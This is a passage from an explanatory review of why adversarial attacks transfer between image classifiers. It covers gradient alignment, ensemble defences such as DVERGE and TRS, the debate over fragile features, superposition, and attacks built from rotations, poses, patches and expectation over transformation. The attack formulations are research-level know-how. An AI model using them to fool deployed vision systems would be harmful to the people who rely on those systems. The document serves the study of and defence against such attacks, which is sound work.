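Attacks stopped transferring because the two models' gradients barely overlap. The part of the quadratic model's score that uses the signal is c·x₁x₂, for some constant c. Its gradient is c·x₂ for the first pixel, c·x₁ for the second and zero everywhere else. Neither pixel alone helps a linear model, because each can be positive or negative in both classes. The linear model's weights, and therefore its gradient, lie mostly on the strokes of the digit. As a result, cos θ is close to zero, and a step along one gradient hardly affects the other model.

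To fool both models, an attacker has to change the strokes and the two central pixels in the same image. The example shows that two accurate but fragile models need not share attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset has a similar property.

### Perturbing activations instead of pixels

Two models that give identical outputs for every image can still fail to share an attack if the attacker changes their internal activations rather than the pixels. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proved this for a simple case in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. The first model turns an image x into a representation φ(x) of H numbers and outputs w·φ(x), where w is a list of weights. The second model rotates or reflects this representation to get Q⁻¹φ(x) and uses the weights Qᵀw. The two changes cancel out, so both models give the same output for every image.

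An attack on the pixels must then transfer perfectly, because both models compute the same function of the image. An attack that adds δ directly to the representation changes the first model's output by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ. The best δ for the first model points along w. The ratio of the second model's change to the first's is

R = (w·Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is now the angle between w and Qw. The formula is the same kind of gradient alignment as before, because w is the gradient of the first model's output with respect to its representation. The difference is that both models receive the same pixels in the same order, while the numbers in a representation have no shared order or orientation.

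If Q is chosen at random, R is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the attack pushes the second model the wrong way. For large H, the average size of R is about

√(2/(πH)).

For H = 512, this is about 0.035, so the transferred attack typically has only 3.5 per cent of its original strength. Gupta and colleagues also bound how often R can be large. For H = 512, fewer than one rotation in 10,000 gives an R of 0.2 or more in size.

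Real networks are not random rotations of one another, so the researchers also trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with different random seeds, to about 95 per cent accuracy. They then looked for a single perturbation that would make the networks assign all 20 images of one class to another chosen class. Perturbations added to the pixels worked about as well, or only slightly worse, on networks not used to compute them. Perturbations added to the activations of a later layer fooled the networks they were computed on but had little effect on the others. Perturbations of the first layer sometimes transferred, possibly because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much at that point.

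Computing the activation attack on up to seven networks at once didn't seem to help, nor did allowing larger perturbations. The pixel attacks may look more transferable here than they would under ordinary limits, because the smallest ℓ∞ budget was 0.25. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is about 64/255, eight times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that attacks on the internal representations of language models and vision-language models transferred only when those representations were closely aligned.

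An attacker who sends a picture to someone else's system can't directly change that system's activations, so these results don't reduce the threat from pixel attacks. Many pixel attacks, including the X-Transfer attacks on CLIP, use a surrogate's activations as a guide, but they still produce a changed image, which every model receives in the same form.

### Ensembles trained to fail differently

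Comparing existing models can show that alignment and transfer are correlated, but deliberately changing the alignment is a stronger test. Several research groups have tried this with ensembles, which combine the answers of multiple networks. If each network has a different weakness, an attack that fools one should not fool the others.

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes two earlier attempts to separate the weaknesses of networks in an ensemble. GAL trains the networks so that their gradients point in different directions, to lower cos θ directly. ADP makes the networks disagree about which wrong answers are most likely. Both kinds of ensemble were still easy to fool in later tests, and Yang and colleagues conclude that neither method had really separated the networks' weaknesses.

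A mathematical argument in *TRS* (2021) helps explain the failure of GAL. Gradient alignment describes the two models only at the original image, and the gradients may turn as the image moves. A model is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the rise in the target's loss is then at most

ε‖g_B‖ cos θ + βε²/2.

If the gradients are perpendicular, the first term is zero and only the second remains. With a budget of 2, the loss could still rise by up to 2 when β is 1, but only by 0.2 when β is 0.1. Two models can therefore have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere while their decision boundaries are very close together.

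*TRS* also proves a minimum for the probability that a targeted attack transfers. In simplified form, it is

C − k·√(1 − S),

where S is the lowest gradient alignment at any image and for any label. C and k depend on the budget, the smoothness and accuracy of the models, and how well the attack works on the surrogate. The smoother the models are, the more closely this minimum follows the alignment. Because S is the lowest value anywhere, a single image with poorly aligned gradients is enough to weaken the guarantee for all of them.

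DVERGE works with the patterns that fool each network rather than with gradients. Suppose an ensemble has two networks, A and B, and the training data include pictures of a ship and a cat. The method makes small, limited changes to the ship picture until one of A's layers responds as it does to the cat. A person still sees a ship, but A is likely to label it "cat". B then trains on the altered picture with the label "ship", so it learns not to rely on the patterns that fooled A. The networks take turns, each training on pictures made to fool the others.

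Ordinary adversarial training, which uses attacks on the network itself, pushes it to stop using fragile patterns. A network in a DVERGE ensemble can keep using them as long as the other networks don't use the same ones. On CIFAR-10, with small ResNets, Yang and colleagues report that this nearly eliminated transfer within the ensemble and reduced its clean accuracy only slightly. Adding more networks made the ensemble more resistant to attacks computed on models outside it. This is good evidence that networks can learn the same task from the same images without sharing most of their attacks, although ordinary training tends to make them share many.

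The method gives less protection against an attacker who has the whole ensemble. Suppose it has n networks with perpendicular gradients, and each network errs once its loss rises by a fraction α of the largest rise the budget allows. The attacker can divide the perturbation equally among the n gradient directions. In the linear approximation, each network's loss then rises by 1/√n of its maximum, so the attack fools all of them if

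n ≤ 1/α².

The same limit applies to the number of orthogonal adversarial directions around one image. With α = 0.2, a single perturbation could fool 25 networks, even if no attack transferred between any two of them. Waseda and colleagues combined two attacks in a similar way when they altered pictures to make two networks give different chosen labels.

Yang and colleagues recommend combining DVERGE with adversarial training when the attacker may have access to the ensemble. *TRS* instead trains the networks to have both perpendicular gradients and smooth losses. In tests with eight white-box attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its ensembles were more robust than six alternatives, including ADP, GAL and DVERGE. If the linear calculation is a fair guide, perpendicular gradients can weaken a white-box attack on three networks by only about 42 per cent, and making each network harder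 to fool probably provides much of the remaining protection.

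## The argument that models share attacks because they learn the same fragile features

DVERGE nearly eliminated transfer within an ensemble by training its networks not to rely on the same fragile patterns. That result fits an explanation of transfer that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) had proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Their argument has five steps:

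1. Images contain patterns that predict the correct label but that a small perturbation can reverse.
2. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, so networks learn to use these fragile ones too.
3. Different networks trained on the same kind of data learn similar fragile patterns.
4. An attack on one network works by reversing them.
5. The same attack therefore tends to fool the other networks.

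If this argument is right, an attack that fools one network usually exploits something in the data, and we should expect it to belong to a family of attacks that transfer across models. There are objections to each of the argument's first four steps.

### Useful and fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

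E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. A useful feature therefore tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if this remains true after the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

E[min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A non-robust feature helps a model classify unaltered images, but an attacker can alter the images so that the feature points to the wrong class on average.

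For a linear feature whose weight vector w has length ‖w‖, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can lower y · f(x) by ε‖w‖ on every image. Suppose the feature starts with a usefulness of 0.3 and ‖w‖ is 2. A budget of 0.1 lowers its usefulness to 0.1, so the feature is robust at that budget. A budget of 0.5 lowers it to −0.7, so the feature is fragile at that budget. Because every feature has a variance of 1, a large ‖w‖ means that real images vary little in the direction of w. A fragile linear feature is therefore a direction in which images differ only slightly, but in a way that depends on their class.

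Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that this definition is too loose. For any robust feature, there is a second function that gives the same values on all real images but changes sharply when those images change slightly. The definition counts this second function as a non-robust feature, so every dataset has some. The argument therefore depends on experiments to show that real photographs contain fragile patterns a network would learn.

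### Training on images that look mislabelled

The main experiment starts with an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class and used projected gradient descent to alter the image so that the network would give it that label. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image, this budget changes each pixel value by about 2.3 on the 0-to-255 scale. They then relabelled the altered image with the target class, so a picture that a person sees as a cat might carry the label "deer". Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

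"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" chooses the target classes in two ways. One version gives each image a random class, and the other always gives each class the next one on the list, so every cat is labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". The paper also tests both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones.

| Training images | Accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on real Restricted ImageNet test images |
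|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. Only the perturbations consistently linked the altered images to what their labels meant, so Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations must contain patterns that also help to classify real photographs.

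The version with fixed targets gave the more striking result. A network that learned from the visible animals would call cats "deer" and get almost every test image wrong. The new network gave the correct label to 43.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images and the shifted label to only 16.2 per cent. When an adversarially trained network supplied the perturbations instead, the new network gave the correct label to 5.8 per cent and the shifted label to 65.5 per cent. These perturbations apparently contained few fragile patterns, so the new network learned from the visible animals.

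In a second experiment, the researchers changed the training data to remove fragile features. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network's representation of it matched that of the original. After ordinary training on the altered images, a network correctly labelled 85.4 per cent of clean test images and 48.2 per cent under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. A network trained the same way on the original images labelled 4.5 per cent correctly under the same attack. Both networks had the same design, so the difference must have come from the data.

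The improvement was limited, though, and accuracy fell to 21.9 per cent at a budget of 0.5. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and measured 2.0 per cent accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained network. They think the supposedly robust images still contain fragile features. Alternatively, some of the vulnerability may not come from the data.

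### Leaked features and learning from errors

The online journal *Distill* published several responses to the relabelling experiment in August 2019. One of them, Goh (2019), *Robust Feature Leakage*, points out that the perturbations might contain faint robust features as well as fragile ones. Suppose a feature is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and the attack can change it by at most 0.1. Random relabelling removes any link between this feature and the new labels. The attack then moves the feature by 0.1 towards the new label, which restores a weak link that a network could learn from.

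Goh measured this leakage by training a linear classifier on the altered images, using only ten provably robust features. With random targets, it reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88 per cent, but Ilyas and colleagues' published figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3 per cent. Using the published figure, robust features could account for at least a quarter of the accuracy above guessing.

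With fixed targets, the same classifier scored 6.8 per cent, worse than guessing. A cat that the attack moves towards "dog" still has a value of 0.9 for the cat feature, so the feature points to the wrong label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had designed the fixed-target version partly to deal with this problem. Goh agrees that fragile features plausibly explain most of that version's result.

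The 43.7 per cent result is therefore better evidence than the 63.3 per cent result, but it depends on the setup. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with larger perturbations, the new network's accuracy was 33.2 per cent under an ℓ2 budget and 23.7 per cent under an ℓ∞ budget. In the ℓ∞ case, the network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reported 21.9 per cent for its version of the experiment. All of these accuracies are above chance, so the effect is real, but networks don't always prefer the fragile patterns to the visible ones.

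*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbations to the images. Wallace briefly trained a ResNet-18, to 63.1 per cent test accuracy, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images, and discarded every image it labelled correctly. A new ResNet-18 trained only on the 18,768 mislabelled images reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on the correctly labelled test set. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing. A second network trained only on those pictures and labels classified 91.0 per cent of real digits correctly.

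Wallace concludes that the relabelling experiment is a case of distillation, in which a new network recovers what an older one learned by training on its outputs. Even a network's errors contain information about what it learned. If it labels a horse on grass a "frog", for example, it may have learned that frogs often appear against green.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that the new network recovers the old one's features, and say this is their own hypothesis. Those features would not help on real photographs unless they were useful there. I think this answers most of the objection, because distillation explains how the information reached the new network but not why it was useful. They also point out that a new network trained on Nakkiran's altered images did not learn the task, even though the wrong labels on those images also match a trained network's answers.

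### Whether different networks learn the same features

To connect fragile features with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images made with the ResNet-50, then compared the results with how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of each design. The better a design learned the real task from the altered images, the more often the attacks transferred to it, and this also held for targeted attacks. We would expect this if some designs pick up the ResNet-50's fragile features more readily than others. But five designs is a small sample, and a design could resemble the ResNet-50 in other ways that both help it learn from the altered images and make attacks more likely to transfer to it.

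Fragile features seem to be less widely shared between networks trained by different methods. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted robust and fragile features from networks trained with labels, and made a set of images from each kind. They trained other networks on these images without labels, using three methods: recognising two altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. To test what each network had learned, they added a simple classifier on top.

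On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the robust features kept at least 79.1 per cent of the accuracy they would have had if trained on ordinary images, whatever the training method. With the fragile features, that figure fell to as little as 30.7 per cent. Attacks also hardly transferred between networks trained by different methods. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

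The test used only fragile features from networks trained with labels. A network trained to fill in missing patches may have different fragile features, which these images wouldn't contain. Still, the results narrow the third step of the argument. Training two networks on the same photographs isn't enough to make them share attacks if their training tasks differ.

Adversarially trained networks raise a different difficulty for this argument. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared which parts of an image different classifiers are sensitive to under attack. Pairs of ordinary classifiers had a similarity near zero, while adversarially trained ones were consistently similar, even across designs. Attacks also transferred more between the adversarially trained classifiers. If shared fragile features fully explained transfer, training that discourages such features should have reduced it.

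One way to reconcile these findings is that images contain many fragile features. Ordinary networks can then learn partly different ones, as DVERGE forces them to do. Adversarial training rules out most of these features, so robust networks have to rely on the few that remain and share the same vulnerabilities.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* offers another reason why robust surrogates work well. Many fragile features may be small parts of visible features, such as a cat's whiskers. An attack on a robust network has to change the larger pattern, which also changes its small parts. To test this, the researchers trained networks on relabelled images, then tested them on images rebuilt to contain only a robust network's features. With fixed targets, accuracy was between 11.1 and 14.3 per cent on most of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 sets, barely above guessing. On a nine-class version of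 ImageNet, it was 21.8 to 25.4 per cent, about twice the rate for guessing. Fragile and robust features therefore overlap, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest the overlap can be small.

### Attacks that work on only one network

Nakkiran's strongest objection is to the fourth step, that attacks work by reversing shared features. Nakkiran designed an attack on a network A to avoid them, using ten other ResNet-18s, B₁ to B₁₀. For an image x with correct label y and target label t, the attack looks for a perturbation within the budget that minimises

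L(A, x + δ, t) + the average of L(Bᵢ, x + δ, y) over the ten networks.

The first term pushes A towards the target label, while the second keeps the other networks on the correct label. Nakkiran then tried the altered images on a newly trained ResNet-18 and counted a transfer only if that network gave the target label. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and those of a fixed-target relabelling experiment for each attack.

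| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success on a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Correct labels after training on the altered images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Shifted labels after training on the altered images | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The attacks on A worked almost as well as before, but they no longer transferred, and a network trained on them learned from the visible objects. This is possible because an image usually has many adversarial directions, so an attacker can find one that other networks don't share.

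Nakkiran also built a dataset in which no fragile pattern seems to exist. Each picture is all black or all white, with a little random noise, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple classifier could separate the two kinds of picture perfectly, even if an attacker moved every pixel by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But after a ResNet-18 had trained on 10,000 of these pictures for long enough to memorise the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test picture. The same network was robust after a single pass through the training data, so its later vulnerability came from overfitting.

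Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also note that Nakkiran's attacks fit the relationship they found across the five network designs, because a new network learned almost nothing from the altered images and the attacks hardly transferred. Nakkiran's result therefore counts against the idea that every attack exploits the data, but supports the link between fragile features and transfer.

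An attacker who isn't trying to avoid transfer can also produce an attack specific to one network. Crawford and colleagues call such attacks "adversarial bugs". To find out how common these bugs are, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and measured how much each perturbation changed the copies' average output. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means as much change as the typical difference between real images of the two classes.

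For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of successful attacks with small budgets hardly affected the copies, but most attacks with larger budgets did affect them. This may partly explain why the smallest possible attacks barely transferred in tests by Waseda and colleagues.

Because this measure counts an attack as exploiting the data whenever it affects the copies, it can't independently show that shared features cause transfer. A separate test supports the distinction by showing that an attack that depends on one network's irregularities can be easy to disturb even on that network. Crawford and colleagues took images altered with a budget of 16/255 and applied the same random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training. Standard attacks still produced the target label 95.1 per cent of the time. Attacks built by Nakkiran's method did so only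 3.9 per cent of the time, and the network returned to the correct label on 85.7 per cent of images.

### When a network stores more features than it has dimensions

A more recent explanation is that the weakness comes from how networks store information. A network represents an image as a list of m numbers. Many researchers think that each concept the network uses, such as "wheel" or "fur", corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. They also call these directions features, although Ilyas and colleagues use the word for functions of the image. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another, so if a network stores more than m concepts, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition.

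Overlapping features interfere. If concept i is present with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, the network's reading of concept j is

aⱼ + the sum over all other concepts i of aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ).

An ordinary photograph contains few of the concepts a network represents, so their combined effect on the network's response to an unrelated concept is usually small. But an attacker can slightly raise or lower the network's responses to many unrelated concepts, choosing each direction so that the effects add up and change its response to the target concept.

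Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied this in an artificial task. The input lists the evidence for each of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most. The network must squeeze the input x into m numbers, h = Wx, with m smaller than k. It then gives each class c a score of w_c · h. To move the answer from class s to class t, the best perturbation under an ℓ2 budget points along

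Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

This vector is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. When the scores are linear, the best ℓ2 step follows this gradient.

The paper gives an example with three classes in two dimensions. Classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in both of two models. Class 3 has the direction (1, 1)/√2 in the first model and (1, −1)/√2 in the second. To turn a "class 1" answer into "class 2", the best attack on the first model lowers the evidence for class 1, raises it for class 2 by the same amount, and does not change the evidence for class 3. The best attack on the second model also lowers the evidence for class 3, by √2 times as much. That evidence should not affect which of the other two classes is ahead, but it does because of how the second model stores it. The cosine between the two attacks is 0.71, so in this case each would keep 71 per cent of its effect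 on the other model.

Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with attacks found by projected gradient descent. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in ten, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. Random directions scored about zero. The match is less informative than it looks because the formula describes a gradient and projected gradient descent follows gradients, so it would also hold for a linear network without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, likewise notes that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

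Changing the amount of superposition is a better test. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 per cent for two classes to 75.8 for four, 31.0 for six and 11.1 for eight. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, a thousand attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

The researchers then trained networks from different random starts and tested whether attacks transferred between them. When the evidence for each class varied independently, the networks arranged their features differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When classes tended to appear in pairs, 33 per cent transferred. When each class tended to appear with its neighbours in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent transferred. Gupta and colleagues also proved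 that attacks on the input still transfer when a whole arrangement is rotated, because rotation leaves the overlaps between its features unchanged.

The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the final scores. They tested whether an attack that changed, for example, "truck" to "car" also changed the scores of other classes, such as "horse" and "ship", in the pattern predicted by the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, enough for each class to have its own.

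Widening the layer barely improved robustness, though. At a budget of 2/255, accuracy under attack was 11.5 per cent with two dimensions and 13.8 per cent with ten, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6 to 89.1 per cent. Stevinson and colleagues take this as a sign that vulnerability isn't due only to limited capacity. Unlike in the artificial task, removing most of the overlap between classes in the last layer left the networks about as easy to attack. Superposition in earlier layers could be responsible, but so could something else. The rise in transfer from 5 to 98 per cent comes only from the artificial task, where the researchers could control how often classes appeared together.

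### The 2025 version of the superposition account

A year earlier, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggested in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, whereas Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it can be enough to produce them. Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct the features. When the features appeared more rarely, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training made the networks pack in fewer. In these small networks, then, superposition and robustness affected each other.

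Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, because they had no way to set the amount of superposition. They also couldn't measure it directly, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to reconstruct the first one's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. It reconstructed activations more accurately for adversarially trained networks, which they interpret as less superposition. But adversarial training might make activations easier to reconstruct for other reasons, such as removing fine detail.

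They also counted how many dictionary features were active in the network's last stage. The average was 126 for clean images and 351 under projected gradient descent, as one would expect if the attack spreads its effect over many features. Under the one-step fast gradient sign method, it was only 128, so a large rise in active features may be typical of only some kinds of attack.

### Results that separate the explanations

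Only the fragile-feature account directly predicts that a network can learn a task from perturbations alone, and that it will learn more from perturbations that transfer. The relabelling experiments and Nakkiran's non-transferring attacks support these predictions. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could produce the same result, because an attack would combine many features that are useful in themselves. This idea would be easy to check on toy networks, where the correct answer to every altered input is known, but neither superposition paper reports a relabelling experiment on its own.

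The superposition account instead predicts that, with the data held fixed, giving a network more room to store features should make it harder to attack, and attacks on it should disturb unrelated classes less. Both happened in the artificial task, but only the second happened in the image classifiers. Fragile features in the data can't by themselves explain the artificial result, because a network trained on the same kind of data was robust once the layer was wide enough. A lack of room also can't by itself explain how Ilyas and colleagues made a network more robust by changing only its training images, unless the new images also gave it fewer features to store.

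If attacks came mainly from overfitting, they should differ from one training run to the next, and stopping training early should make models less vulnerable. Nakkiran's black and white pictures behave this way, and so do many of the weakest attacks on CIFAR-10. But overfitting to random errors does not explain why a standard attack produces the same wrong label on a new network 52.1 per cent of the time.

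The fragile-feature and superposition accounts of transfer are compatible, since both trace it largely to the data. Two networks may share attacks because they learned the same fragile patterns, or because classes that look alike led them to arrange their features in the same way. An experiment by Stevinson and colleagues suggests how to tell these explanations apart. They took a vision transformer already trained on more than 14 million images and trained it further on CIFAR-10 several times. The arrangement of the classes in the narrow layer varied at random from run to run. Attacks should therefore rarely transfer between these networks if that arrangement governs transfer, but should still transfer often if shared fragile patterns govern it. Stevinson and colleagues report no transfer rates for these networks, and a fair test would need transformers trained separately from the start,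 since networks that begin with the same weights are likely to share attacks anyway.

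## Families described by pose, lighting, objects or scenes

A pixel perturbation is a list of thousands of small numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at the list whether it will fool a model. A tilt of 20 degrees, a sticker on a sign or a change from sun to fog is different, because a person can describe it before testing anything. Let T(x; φ) be the photograph x after a change with setting φ, such as an angle, and let Φ be all the settings a tester allows. The failures for that photograph are then

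{ φ in Φ : f(T(x; φ)) ≠ y }.

The tester can draw settings from Φ at random, and the share that cause errors gives the size of the family. Random pixel perturbations almost never cause errors. But a description such as "tilted by up to 30 degrees" also covers settings the model gets right, so it predicts errors well only if most of the settings it covers cause them.

### Rotating and shifting photographs

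The simplest settings are a rotation angle and two shift distances. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width and height. They compared several ways of choosing the change, including a grid of 775 combinations (31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts). The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks.

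| Change to the image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random change | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of ten random changes | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of the 775 combinations | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random guesses at the angle and position lowered accuracy more than 200 steps along the gradient, the reverse of what happens with pixel perturbations. The loss rises and falls many times as these settings change, so a gradient search soon gets stuck on a low peak. An attacker has only three settings to choose, so they can try many combinations without knowing the model's parameters.

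The failures are unevenly spread over images. If every CIFAR-10 picture had the same 39 per cent chance of failing under each random change, fewer than 1 per cent would survive ten changes, but 20.1 per cent did. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images fail for only a small share of the combinations, while a sizeable minority fail for a fifth or more. The angles that fool a network on one photograph also don't form an unbroken range, so a network that fails at 12 degrees may not fail at 15.

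Rotating and shifting a picture can push part of it out of the frame, which might explain some errors. To test this, the researchers placed the images on a larger black background so that nothing was cut off. The worst combination of rotation and shift still lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 73.6 to 15.4 per cent.

Adding random rotations and shifts to the training images raised accuracy under the worst combination of the two from 2.8 to 58.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, but only from 31.4 to 32.9 per cent on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random changes raised the ImageNet figure to 52.8 per cent. The ImageNet network's errors after the first kind of training can't come just from never having seen rotated images, since that training included many.

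### Attacks built to survive many views

An ordinary adversarial image often stops working when someone rotates it or photographs a printout. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), the researchers dealt with this by including the changes in the attack itself, a method they named expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution 𝒯 of transformations, such as random rotations, changes of brightness and camera noise, and looks for the altered image x′ that solves

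maximise E[log P(y_target | t(x′))] subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε.

Here t is a transformation drawn from 𝒯, E is the average over such draws, P is the probability the model gives to the target label, and d measures how different the two transformed images look. At each step the attacker draws a new batch of transformations, computes the gradient through each, and updates x′ using the average gradient.

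The method also works on 3D objects, where x is the coloured pattern on the object's surface and t produces a picture of the object from a random angle and distance, under random lighting. For a given view, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of points on the pattern plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3 with random target labels. For 1,000 altered photographs, the network gave the target label under an average of 96.4 per cent of random transformations. For 200 patterns on ten simulated objects, the average was 83.4 per cent. They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The network labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in two. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and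 was right in ten.

Each of these images or objects has a family across conditions because the attacker searched for one that would work across a whole distribution of them. The results prove that such attacks exist, but not that an adversarial image found in the usual way has a similar family. Universal perturbations, which work across images, didn't automatically survive transformations in preliminary tests by Athalye and colleagues. A wider distribution also generally requires a larger perturbation, and the method doesn't guarantee that an attack will work outside the distribution.

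Some robustness does carry over. The printed turtle worked in real light and through a real camera, even though the simulation had only roughly imitated them. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that attacks designed to withstand random noise also withstood other image transformations better than ordinary attacks did.

An adversarial patch applies the same idea to the rest of the scene. It is a small printed picture that an attacker can place in many scenes to make the model give a chosen label. The attacker may change the pixels inside the patch as much as they like but can't touch those outside it, so an ℓ∞ budget describes the attack poorly. A list of the scenes, positions, sizes and angles at which the patch should work is a better description. The patch must also leave the object visible. Wiyatno and colleagues describe a version for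 object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. This version averages the attack over the regions that the detector considers.

Feature-level attacks, which *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls latent-space attacks, act on a network's representation of an image. They are harder to describe in advance because the numbers in a representation aren't labelled, even though the resulting change may be something a person can name, such as a different texture. Unless someone first works out what a direction in the representation means, a family of these attacks is no easier to describe than a set of pixel perturbations.

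### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

Athalye and colleagues changed an object's surface so that the attack would work in any pose, while Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, changed the pose instead. They used detailed computer models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and things found on streets, and described each pose with six numbers, three for rotation and three for position. Inception v3 was right on 83.2 per cent of ordinary views. On random poses, a million per object under each of three lighting settings, its median accuracy was 3.09 per cent. Accuracy ranged from 0.29 per cent for a jeep to 49.88 per cent for an umbrella.

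The network misclassified the typical object in about 97 per cent of poses, but this figure includes distant views, and the network's correct answers came mainly from close ones. Nobody checked whether a person could recognise the object in every sampled picture. The tests of small changes are less open to this objection because they started from poses that the network had labelled correctly. In these tests, Alcorn and colleagues found that a rotation of about 8 to 10 degrees was typically enough to cause an error. Lighting mattered much less than pose, with accuracy typically differing by only 2.29 percentage points between the best and worst settings.

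AlexNet misclassified 99.9 per cent of the poses that Inception v3 had misclassified with high confidence, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4 per cent. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.67 per cent of random poses of the same objects, so knowing that a pose had fooled Inception v3 barely helped predict whether it would fool AlexNet. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception v3 in only 10.1 per cent of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7 per cent.

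The better evidence comes from YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection of photographs. For 13 objects it could recognise in ordinary views, it failed on 75.5 per cent of the poses that had fooled Inception v3, but only 19 per cent of those Inception v3 had labelled correctly.

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues selected rotated views of 51 objects according to whether one network, EfficientNet, could identify them. For each picture, people and other models chose between the correct name and a wrong one.

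| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

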